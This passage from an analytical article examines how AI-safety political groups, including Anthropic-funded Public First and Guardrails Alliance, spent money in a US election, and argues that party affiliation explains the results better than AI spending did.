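
Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. Guardrails Alliance says its goal is "to make AI money politically toxic", which would include Anthropic's. If Guardrails succeeded completely, candidates would have to refuse help from the other half of the "pro-safety" camp. The two groups also disagreed about Republicans. Public First ran a separate committee to support them because it wanted the issue to belong to both parties. A Republican who voted for strict rules would have weakened the populists' case that only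 Democrats could stand up to the industry.

The AFT signed the Pro-Human Declaration with Bannon and also helped fund Guardrails Alliance, which targeted four Republicans and one Democrat in the general election. This was not dishonest, but it shows how little the declaration restrained its signatories at election time. Weingarten had already said in September that she hoped Democratic politicians would make safety as important as innovation, and that this could "turn the tide" in the election.

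### What the results can show

The populists claimed to have defeated all 11 of their targets, but Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, was on both groups' lists, so they opposed only ten people. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Republicans lost more than 40 House seats to Democrats. Groups that want to win also tend to pick opponents who are already likely to lose.

Public First's results show the same pattern. Gage names four Democrats it supported, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's two bills on advanced AI, and all four won. Of the five Republicans she names, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. If the "pro-safety" money had been decisive, it should have helped candidates of both parties.

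Candidates' party explains the election results much better than the tags do. Gage names 18 Republicans whom AI groups supported or opposed, and 17 of them lost, whether the money came from Anthropic, OpenAI's president or a teachers' union. In one Florida district, the "pro-innovation" network supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat the Republican whom Public First preferred.

The Democratic wave can't explain two of the results. Guardrails Alliance opposed Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, and he lost. But in June, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who later spoke at the assembly, had lost a Democratic primary that centred on AI safety. These results point in opposite directions, and local issues or the candidates themselves may have mattered more than AI in both races.

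To separate the money's effect from the wave's, a researcher would need pairs of similar districts, one where AI groups spent heavily and one where they spent nothing. Even that comparison would be rough, because the groups did not choose districts at random. An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question asked about a technology and a local building dispute together, and people are not always good at explaining why they voted a certain way. The local votes on data centres are better evidence of what the public wanted, because voters decided on the issue directly, without choosing a party.
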